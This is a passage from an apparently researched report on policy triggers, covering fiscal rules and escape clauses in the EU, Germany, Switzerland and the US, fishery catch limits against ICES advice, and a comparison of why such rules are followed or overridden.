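Alonso and colleagues estimated how quickly such gaps close. For a country above its deficit limit, about 58 percent of one year's gap remains the next year. A typical gap of 1.9 points of GDP would shrink to 1.1 points after one year, 0.6 after two and 0.2 after four. For debt the share is 87 percent, so a quarter of the gap remains after ten years. These estimates may overstate how quickly gaps close, because the model assumes that each country returns towards its own average, and for some countries that average is above the limit.

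Governments also change the rules. More than two-thirds of countries with fiscal rules revised at least one between 2020 and 2024, and nearly half loosened their targets. Costa Rica excluded some public bodies from its rule. The Eastern Caribbean Currency Union gave its members five more years, until 2035, to bring debt down to 60 percent of GDP. Some revisions adapted a rule to debts that the pandemic had made unavoidable, so loosening a target is not always evasion. But Acalin and colleagues found that the revisions often did not improve compliance.

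### What a good clause contains

Gbohoui and Medas, in *Fiscal Rules, Escape Clauses, and Large Shocks*, an IMF staff note from the start of the pandemic, recommend that a clause specify five things:

- a short list of events that activate it, all outside the government's control and measurable if possible
- who can activate it, preferably with parliament's approval
- a timetable and procedure for returning to the rule
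- a check by someone independent, such as a *fiscal council*, a non-partisan body that monitors public finances
- a plan for explaining the decision to the public

A clause can also limit how far the government may depart from the rule. Colombia's framework allowed extra spending of up to 20 percent of the expected shortfall in output, so an expected shortfall of 5 percent of GDP allowed up to 1 percent of GDP in extra spending. When Brazil's government asked Congress to declare a "public calamity" in 2020, it gave its reasons, estimated the economic damage and set an end date of December that year.

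About 50 countries activated an escape clause or suspended a rule in 2020, compared with one or two a year in the previous decade. The clauses allowed governments to spend quickly, but many did not specify how to return to the rule. According to Acalin and colleagues, suspensions often lasted three to four years, continuing after the worst of the shock had passed. Panama and Hungary still had active clauses in 2024.

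Governments did not always follow strict clauses either. Panama's clause would have let the deficit rise by only 2 percent of GDP in 2020, so its National Assembly passed a new law that allowed more. Peru suspended its rule for two years by decree instead of using its escape clause. A clause written for ordinary recessions may allow too little borrowing in a pandemic, but the decree also let Peru avoid the conditions its clause would have set for returning to the rule.

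### Do these features improve compliance?

In *When and why do countries break their national fiscal rules?*, Reuter (2017) examined 51 national rules in 20 EU countries from 1995 to 2015. Governments complied in 51 percent of years. Compliance was 29 percentage points more likely when a body monitored the rule during the year and warned the government of a likely breach. It was also more likely where independent institutions monitored or enforced the rule.

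Neither escape clauses nor automatic sanctions made a significant difference. Reuter suggests that governments may not apply them systematically. Rules in coalition agreements did better than rules in law, perhaps because the parties in office had written the agreements, while their predecessors may have written the laws.

In Latin America and the Caribbean, by contrast, Ardanaz, Ulloa-Súarez and Valencia (2023), in *Why Don’t We Follow the Rules?*, found that neither fiscal councils nor formal enforcement procedures had a significant effect on compliance from 2000 to 2020. Many of the councils were new and understaffed. More effective governments complied more often, but this relationship disappeared when the researchers compared each country only with itself over time. Government quality changes slowly, so that test may have had too little variation to detect an effect.

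Optimistic growth forecasts did reduce compliance, even in the stricter test. A government that expects 4 percent growth can present a budget that appears to meet the rule, then miss the limit when growth turns out to be 2 percent. Reuter cites research by Jeffrey Frankel and Jesse Schreger, which found that euro-area governments' forecasts became too optimistic when they were close to breaching the 3 percent limit. The bias was smaller where an independent body made the forecasts, so who computes the indicator matters here as much as it does at Lake Mead.

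All of this evidence has a selection problem, because disciplined governments may write better rules. Voters who dislike debt may elect politicians who adopt strict rules and would have balanced the budget anyway. The timing of adoption may create a similar problem. According to Advisor Perspectives (2026), the consultancy Oxford Economics found that budgets, excluding interest payments, improve by 1.1 percent of GDP in the three years before a country adopts a rule and worsen by the same amount in the next two.

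*Committed to Flexible Fiscal Rules* (Grosse-Steffen, Pagenhardt and Rieth, 2021) studies large natural disasters because they strike regardless of a government's discipline. After these disasters, GDP and household spending held up better in countries with fiscal rules, and their governments spent more freely. The benefit depended on having room to borrow and an escape clause. The finding supports using escape clauses to let governments borrow in a crisis, although countries with rules may still differ from others in ways that help them recover. Whether governments comply in normal years is a separate question.

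### The European Union

The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 set the EU's limits of 3 percent of GDP for deficits and 60 percent for debt, and the Stability and Growth Pact of 1997 set out how to enforce them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, monitors each country and recommends action. The Council, made up of national ministers, decides, and it can eventually fine a country that uses the euro. Ministers therefore judge one another's governments, and each may need leniency later.

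Germany had pressed for the pact, but by 2003 both Germany and France were running deficits above 3 percent. That November, the Commission asked the Council to move both countries a step closer to sanctions. The proposals did not win enough votes, and ministers instead agreed to put the proceedings on hold. In July 2004 the European Court of Justice annulled the decision to suspend them because ministers had not followed the treaty's procedure, but it held that it could not annul the Council's failure to adopt the Commission's recommendations. In 2005 EU governments rewrote the pact to allow more time for correction and more room for mitigating factors.

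Under reforms adopted in 2011, during the euro crisis, a fine proposed by the Commission would take effect unless a qualified majority of ministers voted against it. In 2016 the Council found that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to reduce their deficits. The Commission then recommended fines of zero, and the Council agreed. The 2011 rule made it harder for ministers to block a fine, but it still relied on the Commission to propose one.

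The 2011 reforms also added a *general escape clause* for a severe economic downturn in the euro area or the whole EU. The EU first used it in March 2020. It let governments depart from their planned budget paths as long as they did not endanger their finances in the medium term, and it had no fixed end date. In 2021 the Commission said the main test for ending it would be whether the EU's output had returned to its level at the end of 2019. Output reached that level by the end of 2021, and the Commission expected to end the clause after 2022. It then kept the clause for another year for a different reason, the war in Ukraine and high energy prices, so governments could still lawfully depart from their planned paths.

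*Keep it complex! Prodi's curse and the EU fiscal governance regime complex* argues that the EU's overlapping rules let countries respect the letter of the limits but not the spirit, and uses the general escape clauses as its example. By the time the clause ended, many countries could not have met the old requirement to cut the part of their debt above 60 percent of GDP by a twentieth each year. A country with debt at 140 percent of GDP would have had to cut it by 4 percentage points of GDP in the first year.

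The EU replaced that requirement in April 2024. The 3 and 60 percent limits remain, but each country above them now agrees to a spending path for four years, or up to seven if it promises reforms and investment. Countries with debt above 90 percent of GDP must plan to reduce it by an average of 1 percentage point a year. The new targets are more believable because they are easier to meet, but they also benefit governments that ignored the old ones.

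The 2024 rules include a *national escape clause* for exceptional circumstances outside a country's control that have a major effect on its public finances. In March 2025, less than a year after the rules took effect, the Commission invited all members to use it for defence. A country could exceed its spending path by up to 1.5 percent of GDP a year until 2028, to cover increases in defence spending since 2021. The Council approved its use by 15 countries in July 2025 and by Germany later that year. France, Italy and Spain, which have large debts, were not among them.

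Russia's invasion of Ukraine was clearly outside these countries' control, and the clause has a ceiling and an end date. Its weakness is the return to normal limits. Governments are using it to buy equipment and hire soldiers they will probably still need in 2029, so when it ends they will have to find the money elsewhere or ask for an extension. Ordinary enforcement continues, and six euro countries were in the excessive deficit procedure as of July 2026, according to Advisor Perspectives.

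### Two debt brakes

Germany and Switzerland each have a constitutional rule called a debt brake. Their escape clauses have similar voting requirements but different ways back.

| | Germany (federal government) | Switzerland (federal government) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | In the constitution since 2009, fully binding from 2016 | Approved by voters in 2001, in force from 2003 |
| Ordinary limit | Structural deficit of 0.35% of GDP | Spending equal to revenue, adjusted for the business cycle |
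| Escape clause | Natural disasters and unusual emergencies beyond the state's control | Exceptional needs, such as events beyond the government's control |
| Who decides | A majority of all members of the Bundestag, the lower house | A majority of all members of each chamber |
| Way back | Repayment plan "within a reasonable time frame" | Surpluses that repay the extra spending within six years |

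The Swiss limit is a formula:

spending ceiling = revenue × (trend output ÷ actual output).

If revenue is 80 billion francs and output is 2 percent below trend, the ceiling is about 81.6 billion, so the government may run a deficit of 1.6 billion. If output is 2 percent above trend, the ceiling is about 78.4 billion and the government must run a surplus. Overruns go into an account that the government has to bring back into balance. The government books emergency spending in a separate *amortisation account*, which shows how much it still has to repay.

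The Swiss government followed the rule through the 2010s, and federal debt fell from about 130 billion francs in 2005 to about 97 billion in 2019. During the pandemic, parliament used the escape clause, which left more than 25 billion francs to repay. Repaying that within six years would have required large cuts, and in 2022 parliament extended the deadline to 2035 but kept the debt to be repaid on the books.

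Swiss politicians have also tried to widen the clause. In 2024 some members of parliament proposed a special 15-billion-franc fund for the army and aid to Ukraine that would not have counted towards the ordinary limit. The upper house rejected it. Opponents argued that army spending was foreseeable and belonged in the normal budget.

Germany activated its clause in 2020, 2021 and 2022. By the end of 2021, the government had €60 billion of emergency borrowing authority that it had not needed for the pandemic. A new coalition moved it to a climate fund for use in later years, and opposition members of parliament sued. In November 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down the transfer because the government had not shown how the climate spending was connected to the emergency. The government had also used an emergency declared for one year to borrow in later years, and parliament had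 passed the 2021 supplementary budget after the year had ended.

The ruling required a connection between the emergency and the money, and a separate justification for each year, neither of which the constitution had spelled out. This caused problems because the government had already committed much of the money. Parliament declared an emergency for 2023 in December of that year, after most of the spending had happened. In November 2024 the coalition collapsed, in part because the finance minister, Christian Lindner, refused to suspend the debt brake again for aid to Ukraine.

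In March 2025 parliament amended the constitution. Defence and some other security spending above 1 percent of GDP no longer counts towards the limit, and the states may run small deficits. A special fund can also borrow €500 billion over 12 years for infrastructure and climate projects, an average of about €42 billion a year, which is nearly three times what the ordinary federal limit allows. The outgoing Bundestag passed the amendment after an election because parties that could block it would hold more than a third of the seats in the new Bundestag.

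This change was lawful and public, and it needed two-thirds majorities in both chambers. Supporters point out that a rule from 2009 could not have anticipated the need to rearm. But the defence exemption has no upper limit or end date, so an occasional exception has become a permanent part of the rule. The new coalition also appointed a commission, which began work in September 2025, to propose a wider reform.

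The Swiss debt brake has changed less than Germany's, although this may be due more to differences between the countries than between the clauses. Swiss voters approved their brake by a margin of more than five to one, and Switzerland had neither Germany's backlog of infrastructure repairs nor its NATO commitments.

### Automatic cuts in the United States

Congress has passed several laws that cut spending automatically, a process called *sequestration*, if it fails to control the budget itself. Congress can cancel the cut by passing another law, so it needs no escape clause.

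In 2011 Congress set up a committee to find at least $1.2 trillion in savings over ten years. If the committee failed, cuts would fall on both defence and domestic programmes. The designers wanted the cuts to be so unwelcome to both parties that they would agree on something better. The committee failed anyway. Congress delayed the cuts by two months, and they took effect on March 1, 2013, removing about $85 billion from that year's budget. In April the aviation agency put air traffic controllers on unpaid leave, which delayed flights. Within days Congress passed a law letting the agency move money to bring the controllers back. From the end of 2013 it raised the spending limits in a series of two-year deals, after following the original rule for less than a year.

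The Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010 requires a scorecard of the estimated cost of new tax and benefit laws. If the scorecard shows a net cost at the end of a year, the president must order cuts to certain programmes. Social Security pensions and many other benefits are exempt, and cuts to Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people, cannot exceed 4 percent.

Through 2025, no president had to order these cuts. Congress has repeatedly excluded costly laws from the scorecard, moved the scorecard's balance to a later year or reset it to zero. The 2017 tax law was expected to add about $1.5 trillion to deficits over ten years, which would have required cuts of about $150 billion a year, but Congress waived them within days of passing the law. In November 2025 it cleared the scorecard again after another large tax and spending law. The act may still discourage some smaller bills,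 since their sponsors have to explain the cost, but it has not restrained the largest ones.

A 1997 law set a target for Medicare's total spending on doctors' services, and the target grew roughly in line with the economy. Spending above the target triggered a cut in the fee for every service the next year. A doctor who ordered fewer tests would face the same cut as everyone else, so the rule gave doctors little reason to change their behaviour.

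Medicare's fees for doctors fell by about 5 percent in 2002. Doctors warned that they would stop taking Medicare patients, and from 2003 Congress blocked each further cut, passing 17 laws to do so by the usual count. It usually left the formula in place, because official forecasts included the cuts and repeal would have raised the projected deficit. The postponed cuts accumulated. If a formula requires a 5 percent cut every year and Congress freezes fees instead, the cut needed to catch up is about 23 percent after five years. By early 2015 the scheduled cut was 21 percent, too large for Congress to allow, and that April Congress repealed the formula.

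## Getting governments to follow their own fishing rules

Congress had to pass a law each time it wanted to stop an automatic cut in doctors' fees, but European fisheries ministers can agree on catch limits higher than those their scientific advisers calculate. The advice comes from ICES, the scientific body for the northeast Atlantic, and is not binding. For 2026, the UK and the countries it negotiates with set 31 of 79 catch limits (39 percent) in line with ICES's advice, down from 46 percent in 2025. US managers, by contrast, have closed fisheries when stocks fell below written thresholds.

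### What counts as following the advice

Gilmour and Bell (2026) calculated these figures for Cefas, the government's marine science agency, in *Assessing the sustainability of fisheries catch limits negotiated by the UK*. They first compared each limit with ICES's advice for the stock and failed any limit that was higher. They then applied a second test to some limits, mostly because those limits covered a different area from the stock or because other countries took much of the catch. These limits failed if total catches had exceeded the advice in at least two of the last three years with data, or if the countries had no agreement on sharing the stock.

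Of the 46 limits that failed, 26 were above the scientific advice and 20 matched it but failed the second test. The Blue Marine Foundation, a campaign group, says nearly 60 percent of UK limits were set above scientific advice, but only a third were.

The fall from 36 passes in 2024 and 2025 to 31 in 2026 is also less serious than it looks. Seven limits that had passed now failed, and two for hake that had failed now passed. Three of the seven, for ling, failed because of catches in 2022 to 2024. Three more failed because the UK and the EU had let boats use a little of one area's quota in a neighbouring area, at most 5 tonnes of small-eyed ray and 36 tonnes of sole. Negotiators set the main limits above the advice only for megrim, a flatfish. The record is still slightly better than in 2020, when 27 limits passed.

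Ministers follow scientific advice more often when scientists have better data. For 2026, they followed it for 47 percent of catch limits where ICES could estimate the maximum sustainable yield, but for only 15 percent where ICES had to give precautionary advice, usually based on more limited data. *Taking stock 2024* (2024), by the environmental law charity ClientEarth, shows a similar gap and compares stocks that the EU manages alone with those it shares with the UK.

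| Share of 2024 limits in line with advice | EU-only stocks | Stocks shared with the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Advice based on maximum sustainable yield | 94% | 73% |
| Precautionary advice | 75% | 40% |

Sharing a stock probably makes agreement harder, but the two groups also contain different fish. Ministers had exceeded the advice for 46 percent of stocks that boats mainly catch by accident and 9 percent of stocks that boats target. EU ministers can also reject cuts when the UK isn't involved. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed cutting the limits on accidental catches of western Baltic cod by 88 percent and eastern Baltic cod by 51 percent. Ministers kept the limits at 266 and 430 tonnes, according to 24Kurier's *Państwa UE uzgodniły kwoty połowowe na Bałtyku na 2027 r*.

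### Cod among the haddock

Cod in the North Sea swim among haddock and whiting. ICES advised a zero catch of cod for 2026, but the UK, the EU and Norway set a limit above zero. Since 2020, the cod limit has passed the Cefas test only in 2023, while the limit for North Sea haddock has passed every year.

The haddock fishery is the main reason for allowing some cod. Suppose boats catch one tonne of cod for every 20 tonnes of haddock. If they must stop fishing when they reach the cod limit, a limit of zero closes the haddock fishery too. The industry calls this *choking*. According to World Fishing, preventing this was one of the considerations in the UK–EU talks for 2026. In a record of those talks published by the Scottish Government, both sides agree to look beyond the advice for single stocks where relevant, and to develop rebuilding plans for some depleted stocks. The UK government told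 Parliament that its final position in the talks was above ICES's headline advice for 18 stocks.

This is a reasonable argument for a temporary allowance, since closing a healthy haddock fishery would hurt people who are not trying to catch cod. But an allowance large enough to cover the usual bycatch does nothing to reduce it. The Blue Marine Foundation calculates that the cod population in the Celtic Sea, south of Ireland, has fallen by 96 percent in a decade, and that the limit there would still allow boats to catch nearly all the remaining adults. If so, the limit keeps the fishery open while giving the cod almost no protection.

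### Mackerel and the argument over shares

Boats target mackerel in dense shoals, so accidental catches do not explain its overfishing. Six coastal states fish the northeast Atlantic stock: the EU (which negotiates as one), the UK, Norway, Iceland, the Faroe Islands and Greenland. Russia also fishes it, largely in international waters. The fish spread north-west in the 2000s, and Iceland's catch rose from 363 tonnes in 2005 to 112,286 tonnes in 2008. Iceland wanted a share that reflected this, and the countries that had long fished mackerel did not want to give up theirs.

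The states can all accept ICES's figure for the total and still overfish. If ICES advises 100 tonnes and each of five states sets itself a quota of 25 because it considers that share fair, the quotas add up to 125. ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025) gives the figures for the real stock, shown here in thousands of tonnes.

| Year | Advised catch | Sum of national quotas | Actual catch | Spawning stock |
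|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 922 | 1,091 | 1,032 | 6,389 |
| 2021 | 852 | 1,199 | 1,083 | 6,029 |
| 2022 | 795 | 1,188 | 1,047 | 5,337 |
| 2023 | 782 | 1,188 | 1,057 | 4,156 |
| 2024 | 739 | 991 | 898 | 3,166 |
| 2025 | 577 | 761 | 755 (forecast) | 2,741 (forecast) |

Since 2010, catches have exceeded the advice by an average of 39 percent. The spawning stock peaked at about 12.9 million tonnes in 2014 and has since fallen by more than three-quarters.

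Overfishing only partly explains the decline. The number of two-year-old fish fell from 26.6 billion in 2012 to 2.7 billion in 2023, so the stock would probably have shrunk even if every state had followed the scientific advice. The recommended catches may also have been too high. ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1–8 and 14, and in Division 9.a* (2024) placed the stock above all its reference points. A year later, after revising its methods and adding new data, ICES placed the stock below the lowest one, the biomass limit Blim.

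ICES therefore advised a catch of 174,357 tonnes for 2026, 70 percent below its advice for 2025. Its usual ramp would have allowed 299,010 tonnes, but ICES is more cautious when a stock is below Blim, so it chose the catch that gave the stock an even chance of getting back above that level in 2027.

| Catch in 2026 (tonnes) | Chance that the stock is still below Blim in 2027 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 39% |
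| 174,357 (advice) | 50% |
| 299,010 (ramp) | 57% |
| 755,143 (same as 2025) | 79% |

On December 15, 2025, the UK, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands agreed on a total of 299,010 tonnes, according to the UK government's *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025). WeAreAquaculture's *Norway, UK, Iceland and Faroe Islands agree to a 48% reduction* reports that the Faroese government described this as following ICES's principle. The claim has some basis, since the number appears in ICES's list of options, but ICES advised a different option.

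The four states also gave themselves 79.45 percent of the total, about 237,600 tonnes, which is 36 percent more than ICES had advised for all countries combined. The EU was not part of the deal, and its fishing industry complained to World Fishing that the deal left it too little. According to the European Commission (2025), the EU set a provisional quota for the first half of the year in line with the ICES advice.

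The deal still reduced overfishing. World Fishing reports that it would hold the coastal states to about 107.5 percent of the agreed total, compared with almost 118 percent without it. Russia then set itself a quota of 67,548 tonnes, another 22.5 percent of the agreed total. In June 2026 the other members of the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission, which regulates fishing in international waters, voted to limit Russia to 1,495 tonnes there from late August. The Brussels Times' *Russian overfishing triggers sweeping bans on mackerel vessels in EU, UK waters* adds that the EU, the UK and Iceland would close their ports to Russian vessels carrying more than that limit. The European Commission singled out Russia for the overfishing, but Russia took 9 percent of the catch in 2024, while Norway and the UK together took 53 percent.

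In September 2026, ICES advised a mackerel catch of 352,938 tonnes for 2027, double its previous advice, because the spawning stock had risen back above the critical level, according to Local.fo's *Rising catch quotas offer potential boon for Faroese pelagic fleet*. NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026) describes the same advice as an 11 percent cut. Both descriptions can be correct if the cut is measured against the catch expected in 2026, as ICES measured it the year before. That catch would be about 397,000 tonnes, more than twice what ICES had advised.

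This doesn't show that the original advice was wrong. A catch of 397,000 tonnes would be just over half the 2025 figure, so the fleets had cut back a great deal. The estimates are also uncertain, and the Marine Stewardship Council's *Makrele, Altanto-Skandischer Hering und Blauer Wittling unter doppeltem Druck* (2026) warns that the stock is still close to a critical limit.

In November the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission adopted the advised total for 2027 by majority vote, with Russia voting against, according to Fishnews' *НЕАФК дала рекомендации по промыслу на 2027 год*. The decision reserves 1,765 tonnes for Russia. The four-state deal runs through 2028, so the EU will again have to choose between a quota it considers too small and one that pushes the combined quotas above the total.

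Each state's incentives make this choice predictable. Suppose a state with a 10 percent share leaves 10,000 tonnes in the sea, and the fish grow and breed, adding 15,000 tonnes to later catches. The state gets back 1,500 tonnes and its rivals catch the rest, whereas a government that controlled the whole stock would get all 15,000. Restraint also costs money straight away. Defra's *Economic outcomes of annual negotiations for UK fishing opportunities in 2026* values the UK's quotas for all species at £136 million less than in 2025.

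### A limit with no shares

In 2016 the roughly 30 members of the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission adopted a harvest control rule for skipjack tuna. The rule produced a limit of 470,029 tonnes a year for 2018 to 2020, but the members had not divided it among themselves, so no country had its own quota. They caught about 600,000 tonnes in 2018 and exceeded the limit again in 2019 and 2020.

Scientists later estimated that the skipjack stock was still above its target, which suggests that the limit was cautious or that conditions were good for skipjack. This doesn't show that the rule would protect a weak stock, because the members would have had the same difficulty keeping to the limit.

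### Closures that held

Alaska manages the red king crab fishery in Bristol Bay under a federal plan. State regulations allow a season only if the estimated number of mature female crabs is at least 8.4 million. In 2021 the estimate fell below that, and the state cancelled the season for the first time in more than 25 years. It also cancelled the next season, then reopened the fishery with a small quota in October 2023, after the estimate had recovered.

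The closures cost crab crews and the towns that process the catch a large part of their income. The federal government declared a fishery disaster and allocated about $190 million in aid for this fishery and the neighbouring snow crab fishery, which had also closed, but the aid came well after the lost seasons. Crab fishers asked for an emergency ban on other fishing gear that can harm crabs in an important area, and the government refused. The rule therefore restricted people who fish for crab far more than those who catch it by accident, much as European limits do for cod.

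Federal managers have kept the main Pacific sardine fishery closed since July 2015, when the stock was about 97,000 tonnes, below the 150,000-tonne cutoff. Following the rule had not brought a recovery by 2019, when the estimated stock had fallen below 50,000 tonnes. Many sardine boats also catch squid and anchovy, which limited their losses.

Both closures had a legal basis. Alaska's threshold is in state regulations, and the sardine cutoff is in a federally approved plan. Under the main US fisheries law, the Magnuson-Stevens Act, regional councils may not propose catch limits above the level their scientific advisers recommend. Outsiders can also sue. The conservation group Oceana challenged the government's rebuilding plan for sardine, which largely kept the existing restrictions, and in 2024 a federal judge ruled that the plan did not meet the law's requirements. The UK's Fisheries Act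 includes an objective of restoring stocks but doesn't require ministers to follow ICES's advice each year.

A written rule can also give managers political cover. Kvamsdal and colleagues argue that unpopular decisions are easier to defend when they result from a rule that managers adopted earlier, though they note that managers have revised rules in a crisis.

### Comparing the five fisheries

| Fishery | Who sets the catch | Force of the scientists' number | Who pays for a cut | Result |
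|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast Atlantic mackerel | Six coastal states and Russia, mostly separately | Advice | Each state's own fleet, while rivals may keep fishing | Quotas above the advice every year since 2010 |
| North Sea cod | UK, EU and Norway together | Advice | Mostly boats fishing for other species | Failed the Cefas test in six of seven years |
| Indian Ocean skipjack | About 30 members of a commission | Agreed total without national shares | Nobody in particular | Catches above the limit |
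| Bristol Bay red king crab | Alaska | Threshold in state regulations | Crab fishers, with some federal aid | Closed for two seasons |
| Pacific sardine | US government | Cutoff in a federal plan | Sardine fishers, many with other catches | Closed since 2015 |

Both closures had one government in charge and a binding law, so the effects of the two cannot be separated in these cases. Southern bluefin tuna suggests that several governments can keep to a limit if they agree on their shares first. Each member of the tuna's commission has a national allocation, and members' reported catches stayed below the total quota from 2017 to 2024. The stock had also fallen to a small fraction of its original size, which gave them another reason to keep to the limit.

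Even the sardine closure applies only in US waters, and the stock extends into Mexico, where boats have continued to catch sardine. The US formula leaves out the share of the stock in Mexican waters, but no agreement between the two countries limits Mexico to that share.

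## Why triggers hold or get overridden

The sardine and crab closures cannot show whether having a single government or a binding law matters more. Other fields help answer this, because some binding laws failed and some groups of governments kept to their rule. In the table, "Parties who must agree" is the number of parties whose consent was needed for the response after the indicator crossed the threshold. Zero means the response went ahead unless someone stopped it.

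| Case | Who measures | Fresh decision needed | Legal force | Money set aside | Parties who must agree | Who bears the cost | Escape clause | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mead shortage, 2021 | Interior Department | No | Federal guidelines | No | 0 | Mainly Arizona | Broad | Followed |
| Closing weak US banks, 2006–10 | Banks, checked by examiners | Yes, within 90 days | Statute | Insurance fund | 1 (2 to delay) | Owners, insurance fund | Extensions | Followed |
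| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | Bank, checked by examiners | Yes | Statute | Insurance fund | 1 | Owners, insurance fund | Extensions | Threshold not reached |
| Southern bluefin tuna, since 2011 | Commission's scientists | Yes, every three years | Commission resolution | No | All members | Members' fleets | Exceptional circumstances | Followed |
| Atlantic mackerel, since 2010 | ICES | Yes, every year | Advice | No | 7 | National fleets | None | Overridden |
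| Pacific sardine, 2015 | Government scientists | No | Federal plan | No | 0 | Sardine fishers | None in the formula | Followed |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Plant operator | Yes | Statute | No | 2 | Evacuated residents | None | Followed late |
| Ebola emergency, 2014 | Governments and WHO | Yes | Treaty | No | 1, after advice | Affected countries | None | Declared late |
| German states' Covid brake, March 2021 | Health authorities | Yes, in each state | Political agreement | No | 16 | Shops, residents | States added exceptions | Partly overridden |
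| German federal brake, April 2021 | Federal health institute | No | Statute | No | 0 | Shops, schools, residents | End date only | Largely followed |
| Jamaica's catastrophe bond, 2025 | US National Hurricane Center | No | Contract | $150 million | 0 | Investors | None | Followed |
| Malawi's drought policy, 2016 | Insurer's model | No | Contract | Insurance | 0 | Insurer | None | Threshold not reached, then rewritten |
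| US market halts, March 2020 | Exchanges | No | Market rules | No | 0 | All traders | None | Followed |
| China's market halts, 2016 | Exchanges | No | Market rules | No | 0 | All traders | None | Followed twice, then suspended |
| EU deficit limits, 2003 | European Commission | Yes | Treaty | No | A qualified majority of ministers | France, Germany | Narrow | Overridden, then rewritten |
| Medicare doctors' fees, 2002–15 | Government | No | Statute | No | 0 | Doctors | None | Cancelled 17 times, then repealed |

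These cases come from eight fields and include successes and failures, but they are not a random sample. Overrides get more news coverage than compliance, so the table probably contains too many failures. Pathogen research is missing because outsiders cannot tell how many projects officials should have referred for review. Some entries are judgement calls. For example, China's market halts worked as written before the regulator suspended them, which could count as a success.

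Silicon Valley Bank and Malawi never reached their thresholds. Of the other 14 cases, seven needed no fresh decision, and in five of those the response happened on time and the rule stayed in force. The same was true of only two of the seven that needed a decision. Even if automatic execution made no difference, a random sample would show a gap at least this large about one time in seven. Automatic rules also usually have legal force and need no one else's consent. For both reasons, the individual comparisons are more informative than the totals.

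### Six explanations

The best evidence for automatic execution is Germany's emergency brake, which held better once a federal law took the decision away from the states. Medicare is the counterexample, because its fee cuts were set to take effect automatically but Congress kept passing laws to stop them.

Some governments use rules of this kind in public pensions to trim benefits or raise contributions as the population ages. *Privileging Policy Change?* (Weaver 2016) describes them as changing the default, so that the adjustment happens unless someone intervenes. The harder it is to intervene, the firmer the default. *The Politics of Automatic Stabilization Mechanisms in Public Pension Programs* (Weaver 2011) ranks the possibilities from strongest to weakest. The right-hand column gives a close example of each, mostly from other fields.

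| What happens when the threshold is crossed | Example |
|---|---|
| The response takes effect unless an unusually large majority blocks it | EU fines since 2011 |
| It takes effect unless an ordinary law blocks it | Medicare doctors' fees |
| It takes effect unless the executive blocks it | Canada's pension plan |
| The government must vote for or against it | Southern bluefin tuna quotas |
| The government must do something, but not solve the problem | Consulting the states when Lake Mead is below 1,025 feet |
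| The government must explain why it has not acted | Bank of England letters |
| Someone must publish a report | US Social Security trustees |

*Independent measurement* helped Jamaica, where neither the government nor the investors controlled the storm data. But it removes only one way of evading a rule. ICES is also independent, and the mackerel states still exceeded its catch advice every year. Independence is not always necessary either, since the Interior Department both measured Lake Mead and declared the shortage.

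Unlike the mackerel quotas, the sardine closure was backed by a legal duty. But a legal duty does little if nobody can enforce it, and a treaty did not stop EU ministers from shelving the case against France and Germany. In *Decision-Making Triggers, Adaptive Management, and Natural Resources Law and Planning*, Schultz and Nie (2012) studied six plans for US land and wildlife in which agencies had promised to change course if monitoring showed a stated kind of damage. They found that outsiders often could not tell whether a court would hold the agencies to those promises.

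One of the six plans covers the Pinedale Anticline, a gas field in Wyoming. In 2008 the Bureau of Land Management, the federal agency in charge, committed to choosing a remedy from a list if the mule deer herd fell by 15 percent compared with a reference area. Three gas companies provided $36 million for monitoring and remedies. Researchers later found that the herd had fallen to less than half its 2001 size, which tripped the trigger, but when Schultz and Nie wrote, it was still unclear what the Bureau would do. A conservation group complained that the companies had designed the list and that drilling would change only if they agreed. A federal court upheld the plan under the environmental review law, which requires agencies to discuss remedies but does not by itself compel them to carry any out.

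Pinedale also shows that setting money aside does not guarantee a response if the rule leaves the choice of remedy open. US Army rules are stricter. A project cannot start until the promised remedies have funding or the environmental review has dealt with the lack of funding.

A rule should be harder to keep when its costs fall on a few organised people, as they did on Medicare's doctors. Sardine fishers also bore a concentrated loss, yet their closure held, perhaps because many of them could catch squid instead. Jamaica's investors lost $150 million but could not refuse to pay. Whether people can still stop the loss when the threshold is crossed probably matters more than how many of them lose.

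Whether a trigger holds also depends on the direction of the adjustment. *Automatic Government* (Weaver, 1988) reports that by 1988, programmes making up more than a third of the US federal budget rose automatically with inflation. This was surprising, because legislators had given up the chance to vote for popular increases themselves. Millions of people will defend a rule that raises their pensions and want to stop one that cuts them.

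*Shared control* weakened the German states' brake and the mackerel limits, but not the southern bluefin tuna quotas. It also matters whether many parties must agree to act or to stop the action. A closure is more likely to fail if 16 states must each impose it than if a law imposes it and any one of them can refuse to lift it. For the same reason, Weaver expects automatic pension cuts to last longer in political systems with many points at which someone can block a new law.

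Institutions are more likely to rewrite a threshold that no longer fits the facts, as when the Fed dropped its 6.5 percent unemployment figure and Malawi's insurer changed the type of maize in its model. But they sometimes follow a rule that fits badly, as WHO did in 2009 when it declared pandemic phase 6 even though the H1N1 virus was mild in most people.

### Cancelling and rewriting

People who can change a rule seldom need to defy it. They can cancel the response once and keep the rule, as Congress did with scheduled cuts to doctors' fees, or they can rewrite the rule. Skipped cuts may add up to a total that nobody could accept, even though cancelling looks milder than rewriting. Rewriting avoids that buildup but shows everyone that the next threshold is negotiable.

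In 1997 Helmut Kohl's government in Germany passed a "demographic factor" that would lower pension benefits as people lived longer. The opposition Social Democrats had refused to take part in the reform, and they abolished the factor after winning the 1998 election. In 2004, still in government, they passed a similar mechanism under a new name, the "sustainability factor", with a floor below which pensions could not fall.

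In 2008, a year before an election, a coalition of the two largest parties suspended a separate scheduled reduction for two years. Pensions rose by 1.1 percent that year instead of 0.46 percent. The coalition argued that pensioners should share in the economic upswing. The suspension was expected to cost €2.6 billion over the two years. The coalition moved the skipped reductions to 2012 and 2013, whereas the Medicare postponements set no dates for catching up.

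Weaver concludes from the records of Canada, Sweden and Germany that gradual erosion is a greater danger than outright repeal. Erosion is most likely when the rule imposes large losses or an election is near, and repeal becomes more likely when a party that never supported the rule takes power. Three countries with capable civil services are a narrow base, but the Medicare record fits the conclusion about erosion, and the end of Kohl's factor fits the one about repeal.

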